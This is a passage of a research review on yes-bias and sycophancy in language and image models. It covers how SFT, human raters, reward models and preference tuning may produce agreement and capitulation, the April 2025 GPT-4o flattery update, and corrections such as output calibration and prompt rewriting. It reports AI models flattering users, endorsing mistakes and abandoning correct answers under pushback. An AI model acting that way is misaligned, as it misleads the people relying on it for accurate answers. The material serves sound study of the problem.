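| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 74% | 98.5% | +0.73 | −0.25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79% | 15% | −0.06 | +0.64 |
| Idefics2 8B | 62% | 57% | +0.19 | +0.05 |

LLaVA-NeXT mostly chose option A, whichever answer was listed there. Testing only the first order would have made it seem about as biased towards "true" as LLaVA-1.5. Idefics2 had only a mild preference for "true", and gave the same answer in both orders 93% of the time.

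Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on all the question types, or on all except the spatial ones, made it answer "true" to 92–100% of the statements, whether "true" was option A or B. (This range includes an early version of the training with a faulty loss function.) Fine-tuning on spatial questions alone left the rate at 75–80% when "true" was option A, about the same as before fine-tuning.

Training on all the question types mainly changed LLaVA-1.5's bias. When "true" was option A, the model's criterion moved from about −0.7 to −1.5, while its sensitivity fell only slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.5.

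This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to affirm. The usual explanation, a surplus of "true" among the training answers, can't be the cause here because none of the training questions asked for "true" or "false". Training on the spatial questions didn't have this effect, although they had the same three-option form as the others. Perhaps training on the other subjects strengthened a preference that LLaVA-1.5 already had. That would fit the results for the other LLaVA model, which had no such preference before training and didn't start answering "true" regardless of order when trained with Chodavarapu's corrected loss.

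LLaVA-1.5 moved towards "yes" on POPE too. On the hardest subset, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image, the model's share of "yes" answers rose from 43.0% to 61.7%. The training included two extra terms that push a model away from wrong answers, but they weren't responsible, since imitating the right answers alone raised the share to 58.8%. With randomly chosen absent objects, the share rose from 38.1% to 49.4%, which removed a bias towards "no", and accuracy went up by 2.6 percentage points.

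In the faulty version of the training, about 97% of the scored positions were placeholders for the image, so it contained almost no information about which answers were right. It still raised the share of "yes" answers on the hardest subset to 86% on average, though the share varied widely between seeds. So a model can drift towards "yes" because training has damaged it, and a drift after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the examples taught the model to agree.

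### Altered illusions

Current image models can also say yes too often for reasons that may have little to do with the answers in their fine-tuning examples. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family yes/no questions about classic optical illusions. Some of the images had been altered so that the illusion no longer held. For example, two circles that only look different in size in the original illusion were made to actually differ. Without tools for inspecting the image, the models were almost always right about the genuine illusions and did far worse than chance on the altered ones.

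Even with tools, a model would often draw a straight reference line next to a line that visibly curved away from it and then report that both were straight.

Wang and Wang suggest that nearly all the illusions in the models' pretraining data were genuine, so the models give the textbook answer to anything that resembles one. They didn't test this by examining or changing the training data. Their explanation concerns pretraining images, so it wouldn't make SFT responsible. The models also favoured the illusion in multiple-choice questions, where the answer wasn't "yes", which points to a mistake about these particular pictures more than to a general yes-bias. Asking two opposite questions about each altered image would help to distinguish the two.

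### Scoring the training data of text models

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, the study that found most sycophancy already in place after SFT, is the most detailed attempt to trace agreement in text models to particular training examples. The researchers looked for a direction in each finished model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, then measured how far each training example lies along it.

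The model processed 450 of Perez and colleagues' opinion questions twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other letter. At a given layer, the activations at the final letter are a list of a few thousand numbers. Subtracting the second list from the first and averaging over all 450 questions gives the direction. The agreeing answer was A in half the questions, so that a preference for A would cancel out.

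Next they checked that the direction affects behaviour, by adding it to the activations while the model replied to 20 users with dubious beliefs or plans. Another model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it rose only from 27 to 28, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.

Finally, they ran samples of the training data through the model. For each example x, they averaged the activations over the answer to get ā(x), subtracted μ, the average over all the sampled training data, and projected the result onto the direction v, scaled to length 1:

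s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

Suppose v has two numbers instead of thousands, (0.6, 0.8), and an example differs from the average by (0.10, −0.05). The example's score is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, which means it is slightly more sycophantic than average. For preference data, the stage scores use the preferred answers.

| Model | Average score, SFT | Average score, preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
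|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

SFT and preference-tuning data score about the same per example, but the models see far more SFT examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets are also SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that SFT probably exposes models to more sycophancy than preference tuning does.

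The argument from volume is weaker than it looks. Preference tuning learns from the difference between two answers, so the average score of the preferred answers is a poor guide to what it teaches. In all three models, the preferred answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones, so preference tuning does push along this direction. A single pair could also change a model more or less than a single SFT example. A score of zero only means "average for this training data", so multiplying scores by the number of examples doesn't give a meaningful total.

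It's also doubtful that the top datasets are sycophantic. The highest-scoring one for OLMo 3 consists of school maths problems about invented people. Nobody is looking for approval in a typical example, where a beef farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report and the answer explains how to calculate the change. Tülu 3's top dataset is similar. The researchers note that high-scoring data often contains named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a style of writing. Very short answers can also get extreme scores, which affects two datasets near the top of the lists, FLAN for OLMo 3 and OpenHermes for SmolLM3.

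The ranking of datasets can depend on which checkpoint is used to score them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the base models, OLMo 3's datasets came out in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91), but for Tülu 3 the correlation was only 0.18.

The researchers say the scores don't prove causation. A score describes how a model represents a text, which may differ from what the model would learn by training on it. A causal test would be to remove the highest-scoring datasets, repeat the training and measure the change in sycophancy.

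Adding a lot of the direction had the side effect of making the models lean towards "Agree", even when the user disagreed with the statement and "Disagree" would have been the flattering answer. In SmolLM3, where most of the test questions offered "Agree" as option A, this raised the log-odds of A by 3.5. With the options swapped, it lowered them by 1.4. Most of the effect therefore came from the word "Agree" or its meaning, and the rest came from the letter. The direction seems to mix siding with the user and affirming the statement, and the scores can't separate the two.

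### Answers written by other chatbots

Even if SFT examples teach models to agree, that tendency may originate with raters. Much of the SFT data for these models comes from more advanced chatbots that had already gone through preference tuning. If raters taught those chatbots to be agreeable, a new model can learn the same tendency by imitating their answers, even if no rater has judged its own. Measuring sycophancy after each stage would then show it emerging during SFT, although it began in another model's preference tuning.

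The same could be true of the early image models, since language models wrote many of their fine-tuning examples. GPT-4 even wrote the examples that Liu and colleagues used to correct the imbalance.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a preliminary check using Reddit posts that each have two replies written by people. The replies that Reddit users preferred scored between −0.11 and −0.16, well below both the SFT and the preference data. The less popular replies scored even lower, so this gap probably reflects how differently people and chatbots write, and it isn't good evidence against human taste as the source. Within each pair, the preferred reply scored higher only about 52% of the time, by 0.006 to 0.010 on average. Reddit users therefore seem to favour higher-scoring replies very slightly, but they vote for their own reasons, and they aren't the raters who shaped the chatbots that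 wrote the SFT answers.

A better test would use one chatbot whose developers have released checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. Researchers would give both checkpoints the same prompts, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. If the copy trained on the preference-tuned checkpoint's answers agreed more, raters' preferences would have influenced it through imitation alone.

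## Do human raters reward agreement, and does preference tuning amplify it?

People choose agreeable answers slightly more often than less agreeable ones. Preference tuning can amplify this, but it doesn't always make models more agreeable. In OLMo 3, it made the model give in to objections far more often, even though the preferred answers usually corrected users' mistakes. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, reward models learn this preference, and training against the reward strengthens it. The evidence supports each of these claims only some of the time.

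### What people choose

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often adapted their answers to the user's views. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected. All five had been trained with human feedback, so comparing them couldn't show whether the feedback was responsible, and the researchers therefore analysed the feedback itself.

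They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

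Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α is the feature's effect on the log-odds of choosing A, and σ turns log-odds into a probability.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, but the effect was small. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise equal, people would choose the one that matched the user's views at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

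The feature also covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so leaving the meat out of a recipe for a vegetarian would count as agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement in the preference datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from competing models. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values. A language model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and judged whether the claim was valid.

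| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer is less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less agreeable | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
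| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Part of this preference is good judgment, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, as the usual explanation of sycophancy predicts.

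Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, these gaps don't control for writing quality, so some of the more agreeable answers may have won for other reasons. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a collection are valid, even justified agreement could teach a model that agreeing with users is generally rewarded.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why raters might favour agreement. They may share the user's belief, or they may find an agreeing answer more supportive even if they don't. If shared beliefs matter a lot, the preference for agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena voters do. Those voters' large gap on invalid moral claims fits this prediction, but their overall gap is slightly smaller than that of the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were only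 playing the part of the user.

Sharma and colleagues also tested crowdworkers on 266 misconceptions, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, the crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the users who held the misconception, so the result is better evidence that people can be fooled than that they like to hear their own views repeated.

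### What reward models learn

The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, was tested on the same comparison. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Both comparisons were severe tests, because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The 95% figure may also reflect the reward model favoring detail more than agreement.

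Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections had the higher average on the rest.

A user's suggestion can also change which answer a reward model ranks first. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Adding a wrong suggestion from the user made the models favour the wrong answer on 22% to 55% of the questions where they had favoured the right one, depending on the model.

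Replacing human raters with an AI, even one given written principles, doesn't guarantee a reward free of this bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to judgments that Google's Gemma made using the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### When optimization raises agreement

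A reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others could push a model either way. Shapira and colleagues work out which way it goes. They consider an idealised form of RLHF that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, the trained model's probability of an answer y is then

p_new(y) = p_start(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales by the constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

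Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. The change in the probability of agreement is the covariance, under the starting model, between A and the factor exp(β r), divided by Z. Because A is either 0 or 1, this simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors for agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this is the same as asking whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

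For example, suppose a user writes "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia". The starting model agrees 30% of the time, corrects the user curtly 50% of the time and corrects them with an explanation 20% of the time. The curt correction gets a reward of 0 and the explained one gets a reward of 2. The next table shows how often the trained model agrees when agreeing gets a reward of 1 and when it gets a reward of 3.

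| Optimization strength β | Agreement has reward 1 | Agreement has reward 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 56% |
| 1 | 29% | 75% |
| 2 | 16% | 91% |

When agreement has a reward of 1, its frequency first rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. The two corrections, weighted by how often the model gives them, have an average reward of only 0.57 because most are curt, so weak optimization favours agreement. Stronger optimization concentrates on the highest-reward answer, the explained correction. When agreement has a reward of 3, it has a higher reward than even the explained correction, so its frequency keeps rising.

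The starting model matters because of the term p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the model almost never agrees or almost always does. Suppose the model above agreed only 1% of the time, with the two corrections in the same proportion as before. At β = 1 and a reward of 3, training would raise agreement to about 7%, compared with 75% for the model that started at 30%. So pretraining and SFT help determine how much agreement preference tuning can add.

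Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward for agreement back to the raters. Reward models usually treat the difference between two answers' rewards as the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters' choices fit this assumption, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive on average.

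Raters can choose agreement more than half the time even when weak optimization would reduce it. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten equally common corrections, one of them excellent. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of the other nine, but only 1% of the time against the excellent one. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. A majority preference for agreement among raters, such as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, therefore isn't enough to predict what training will do.

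The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. To test its prediction, Shapira and colleagues used one model's answers to sort prompts by whether a reward model favoured agreement or correction. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement where it favoured correction. The same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting, so the experiment confirms the amplification step but doesn't show that raters caused the reward model to favour agreement.

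Earlier results from Anthropic's models were mixed, as one would expect from this theory. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the poetry mistakes and to praise arguments because the user liked them. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, and the training didn't remove it.

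Instructions to an AI rater can also create a reward for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rule for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning. A language model graded the answers by these rules or by rules that favoured the opposite value.

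After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite and 37.9% for a copy with neutral rules. The gap between the first two had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points. This is a small effect, given that the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 random values, sometimes the copies trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often, and sometimes those trained on its opposite did.

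### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of user approval pushing a model towards sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

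OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this reward and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

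The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and its results on the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

This account supports the idea that rewarding approval can make a model sycophantic. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and described several changes that may have acted together. It didn't publish a comparison in which only the thumbs ratings differed, so their share of the effect is unknown. Preference tuning also worked in both directions in this account, since the main reward had been limiting the behaviour that the user ratings encouraged. The change was in flattery and emotional validation, so it is little evidence of how often GPT-4o answered "yes"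 to factual questions.

### More capitulation from neutral data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a rise that is much harder to blame on raters. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 MMLU questions that it answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model abandoned 12.5% of its answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% at the end of training. (They call this sycophantic agreement, but it is capitulation, since the objections name no other answer.)

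OLMo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. In nearly half of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No one compared the answers in these pairs, because the developers assumed the larger model's would be better. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer in most of the other pairs.

The data doesn't visibly reward giving in to the user. Only 4% of the pairs involve conversations of more than one turn, and 11 pairs include a factual correction from the user. In those 11, both answers comply with a reasonable request. The data also doesn't reward agreement with mistakes. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. By the usual explanation, training on such data should make a model less sycophantic.

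Blank and colleagues suggest that the trained model learns the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, and this may leave faint traces throughout its writing. To test this, they had different pairs of models write new answers to the prompts and repeated the training. The next table shows some of the results, with how often each writer gives in to objections in brackets.

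| Wrote the preferred answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Capitulation after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in capitulation across 15 trained models. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller model gives in more, and preferring its answers raised capitulation above the SFT level of 12.5%. The effect therefore isn't just a result of preferring the larger model.

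The last two rows don't fit, however. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but tuning a model to prefer the 14B model's answers nearly doubled capitulation. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models must matter too. Perhaps a model that learns to be more responsive to instructions also becomes more responsive to objections.

The training objective matters as well as the data. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint to imitate the preferred answers and ignore the rejected ones, capitulation rose to 21.3%, less than half of the increase under DPO. Six other methods that also use rejected answers raised it to between 32% and 45%. Moving away from the weaker answers thus seems to produce much of the effect. (The figures for two of the six methods are less reliable, because those models often failed to give a readable answer.)

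But the objective doesn't create capitulation on its own. Reversing which Qwen model wrote the preferred answers almost eliminated capitulation, even though the objective stayed the same. The reversal also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 56% to 39%, partly because its answers became too long for the test's length limit, so it wasn't a usable fix.

Removing the preference pairs that seemed most responsible barely reduced capitulation either. The researchers compared each pair's effect on the model's internal activations with the change that DPO had caused, and removed up to 60,000 of the closest matches. Training on a random 75,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models was enough to reach 31.1% capitulation, about the same as the official DPO checkpoint. If the signal is spread thinly across the pairs, checking them one at a time for sycophancy will miss it.

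Human raters could still have contributed indirectly, if Qwen3 32B learned to give in during its own preference tuning. But OLMo 3 would then pick up this tendency from Qwen3 32B even if every label in OLMo 3's own data were fair.

### Why preference tuning often has little effect

The main evidence against blaming preference tuning comes from testing models at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Yao and colleagues found that it made Tülu 3 capitulate less but OLMo 2 capitulate more.

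Blank and colleagues' results agree with this more than their title suggests. In the official Tülu 3 models, DPO lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, DPO raised capitulation to 27.0%. So the effect of preference tuning depends heavily on the data, and an average over a few models is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

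The measured effect of DPO also depends on the test. On OLMo 3 7B, *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that DPO only slightly raised the rate of wrong changes under escalating rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues found that capitulation more than doubled. A likely reason is that strong pressure already worked so often after SFT that DPO could add little, while milder objections left room for an increase. When Blank and colleagues' objections named a specific wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint switched 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%.

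### Would it raise "yes" on a neutral question?

Rewarding agreement with users doesn't necessarily produce a yes-bias, because a neutral question states no view to agree with. Under the formula for RLHF, it would do so if the word "yes" also earned extra reward regardless of whether it was correct. When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, training adds β times the difference between their rewards to the log-odds of "yes". Suppose that β is 1, a correct answer earns 1 point and "yes" always earns an extra 0.5. The log-odds of "yes" then rise by 1.5 on true statements and fall by 0.5 on false ones. Training has therefore added 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer and 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. Without the extra reward for "yes", it would favour correct answers more strongly without adding to the yes-bias.

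A reward model could learn such a bonus by overgeneralising. People assert things far more often than they deny them, so an answer that agrees with the user will usually be affirmative. If raters favour agreement, affirmative wording would correlate with high ratings, and the reward model might score it highly even when the user has stated no opinion. Raters may also take a question as a hint about what the user believes. People often ask about things they already think are true, so "yes" can seem like the agreeable reply to "Is it true that X?".

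None of the experiments above measures this bonus, because each involves a user's claim, preference or objection. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, which showed a jump in "yes" answers to grammar questions. The jump disappeared when the models answered with letters, and the two models may also differ in other ways.

A direct test would have a reward model score "yes" and "no" as replies to neutral questions in opposite pairs, such as "Is it true that X?" and "Is it false that X?". Averaging the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no" over each pair would cancel out the reward for being correct and leave any bonus for "yes". Asking the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints the same questions would show whether preference tuning had made "yes" more likely.

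OLMo 3 would be a good model to start with, because DPO might change its yes-bias and capitulation in opposite directions. On logic questions, Qwen3 0.6B strongly favours "yes" and Qwen3 32B slightly favours "no". If DPO passes on differences in yes-bias, as it seems to do with differences in capitulation, training on the two models' answers should make OLMo 3 say "yes" less often but give in more often when a user objects.

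## Which interventions reduce the bias?

The most reliable way to remove a yes-bias is to adjust the model's answer probabilities, but this requires questions with known answers and doesn't reduce deference or capitulation. Other methods reword the prompt, retrain the model or alter its activations. Several of them reduce deference or capitulation, but they often make the model reject true claims or ignore good evidence.

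### Correcting the outputs

Bhatt and Ivanova's first correction, which measured the pull towards "yes" without asking a question, often overshot. Their second estimates the pull from the test questions themselves. On 80% of the questions they calculate

c = ½ [average log p(yes) − average log p(no)]

On the other 20%, they subtract c from log p(yes) and add it to log p(no), which lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2c. They repeat this with different splits until they have corrected every question. (The paper describes the signs the other way round, which would double the pull instead of removing it.)

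This works if the pull toward yes adds a constant to the log-odds. Averaged over equal numbers of true and false statements, the effect of the model's knowledge roughly cancels out, so the average log-odds, 2c, is approximately the pull.

In the following invented example, the first two questions serve to estimate c and the third is new.

| Question | log p(yes) | log p(no) | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
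|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an iguana bask in the sun? | −0.3 | −2.3 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Does a trolley bask in the sun? | −0.7 | −1.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Does a kettle bask in the sun? | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.0 |

The model first answers "yes" to all three questions. The average log-odds of the first two are 1.4, so c is 0.7. After the correction, the model still answers "yes" to the iguana question but answers "no" to the trolley and kettle questions.

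Across Bhatt and Ivanova's four combinations of question set and prompt, this correction removed between 91% and 106% of the average bias (more than 100% means a slight bias the other way). Accuracy rose by 1% to 7% of its original value, although the MPT models became less accurate on the bare property questions. The correction doesn't remove exactly 100% because an average log-odds of zero doesn't guarantee equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. A few very confident answers can move the average a long way.

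*RBCorr* extends the method to questions with three or four options. It averages each option's log-probability over a small calibration set, then subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on every other question. With only "yes" and "no" as options, this gives the same answers as using c. Bhatt and Ivanova tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found little gain above 100.

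The benefit depends on how biased the model was. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the reading questions rose from 59% to 88%. For the tuned version it rose by only 2 percentage points, and on the property questions it didn't change.

These corrections require knowing the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", because a surplus of "yes" may be correct. Suppose 80% of the statements in a test are true, and an unbiased model gives true statements average log-odds of +3 and false ones −3. The overall average is then +1.8. The correction would treat this average as bias and subtract it, so every true statement with log-odds between 0 and 1.8 would get a wrong "no". *RBCorr* avoids this by calibrating on a set with equal numbers of each answer, which requires labels. Someone who knows the overall share but not the individual answers could instead set the threshold so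 that the model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Questions of value have no answer key, but asking each one together with its opposite balances the set.

A correction also has to be estimated again for each new dataset, model or prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction calculated for one worked on another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of those between models or between prompts did. Using a correction from another model in the same family made the bias slightly worse on average.

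Subtracting a constant leaves the model unchanged, so it suits tests and automated graders better than conversation. It reduces yes-bias only in the narrow sense, because it can't cancel the effect of a user's stated opinion, which shifts the answer in a direction that varies from prompt to prompt.

### Changing the question

Putting one example answered "yes" and one answered "no" in the prompt is easier, since it doesn't require access to probabilities. It reduced the bias in three of the four model families Bhatt and Ivanova tested, but not in MPT. Asking each question with the examples in both orders would be safer, because models can favour the answer of the last example.

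Users can reduce deference by asking a question instead of asserting a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", as ten assertions, ranging from a plain statement to "I am convinced that...". They gave the questions and assertions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and their scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

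The researchers then tested having a model rewrite each assertion as a question before it was answered. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the assertion and another answered, seeing only the question. In the one-step version, the same model rewrote the assertion and answered the question. In a third group of prompts, they told the model to answer "without being sycophantic". The paper's estimates imply that this instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.6 for one-step rewriting and 5.4 for two-step rewriting. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the instruction did.

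Part of the difference between questions and assertions may come from the scoring, because when the user only asks a question, the grader has no stated view to check the model's reply against. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting can change what the user meant, and that people who want reassurance may find the replies less supportive. They didn't test whether the replies stayed factually accurate. Rewriting also wouldn't remove a yes-bias, because the model still has to answer a yes/no question.

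Huang avoided the yes/no format by having the model read a moral dilemma with two courses of action and write what it would do in its own words. A second model classified the decision as one course, the other, or no clear commitment. Huang used two model families as classifiers, and they agreed on 99.3% of about 23,000 replies. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course. Neither swapping the order of the classifiers' options nor relabelling them reversed any decision.

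The resulting decisions also correlated well with the same models' numerical ratings of the actions (a median of 0.87). They correlated equally well with yes/no answers averaged over opposite questions, which suggests that such averaging also avoids the bias. Both methods multiply the number of calls to a model. Free-text answers remove the bias towards a particular word, label or affirmative verdict, but a model could still favour whichever action the prompt describes first. The free-text method is also untested on factual yes/no questions.

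Asking a model to reason first is less dependable. In Huang's study, substantial reasoning shrank the largest apparent biases but didn't affect every component equally. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for the last option, from −0.13 to −0.02, but left the preference for one of the words in place. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19, then fell to +0.11 as the requested effort increased further. The models also often produced no reasoning when asked for it. At the low setting, this happened on 96.5% of calls to Sonnet 4.6 and 99.1% of calls to Sonnet 5.

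### Changing the training data

In an early attempt to reduce deference, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on automatically generated examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The models then repeated the user's view less often on questions without a right answer, and they no longer endorsed false sums just because the user did. The method worked best when the researchers first removed claims whose truth the model didn't know. This makes sense, because an example about an unknown fact can only teach a model to side with or against the user, not to rely on its knowledge.

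Adding preference training can work better than imitation alone. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots for autistic children, which should neither confirm a child's mistake nor follow an attempt to change the subject. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, three existing chat models avoided both errors in 29–36% of test dialogues. Fine-tuning on therapists' dialogues raised this to 58–64%, and preference training with DPO on about 900 pairs of replies then raised it to 79–87%.

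Ordinary DPO compares whole replies, so it also changed the probability of harmless words that the good and bad replies share, and the models began to repeat themselves. Lai and colleagues' version gives more weight to the words in the bad reply that differ from the good one, and it scored 88–92%. But every test dialogue contained a mistake or an evasion, so a chatbot that never confirmed anything would have scored 100%.

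Preference tuning can reduce yes-bias in models that answer questions about images. For *VAPR*, Wadhawan and colleagues made 30,000 answer pairs by having GPT-4o put one error into each correct answer, such as changing "four planes" to "six planes", while keeping the length and style the same. If the wrong answers, called hard negatives, were also longer or clumsier, a model trained with DPO could learn to avoid those features and ignore the image. The yes/no questions had equal numbers of yes and no answers.

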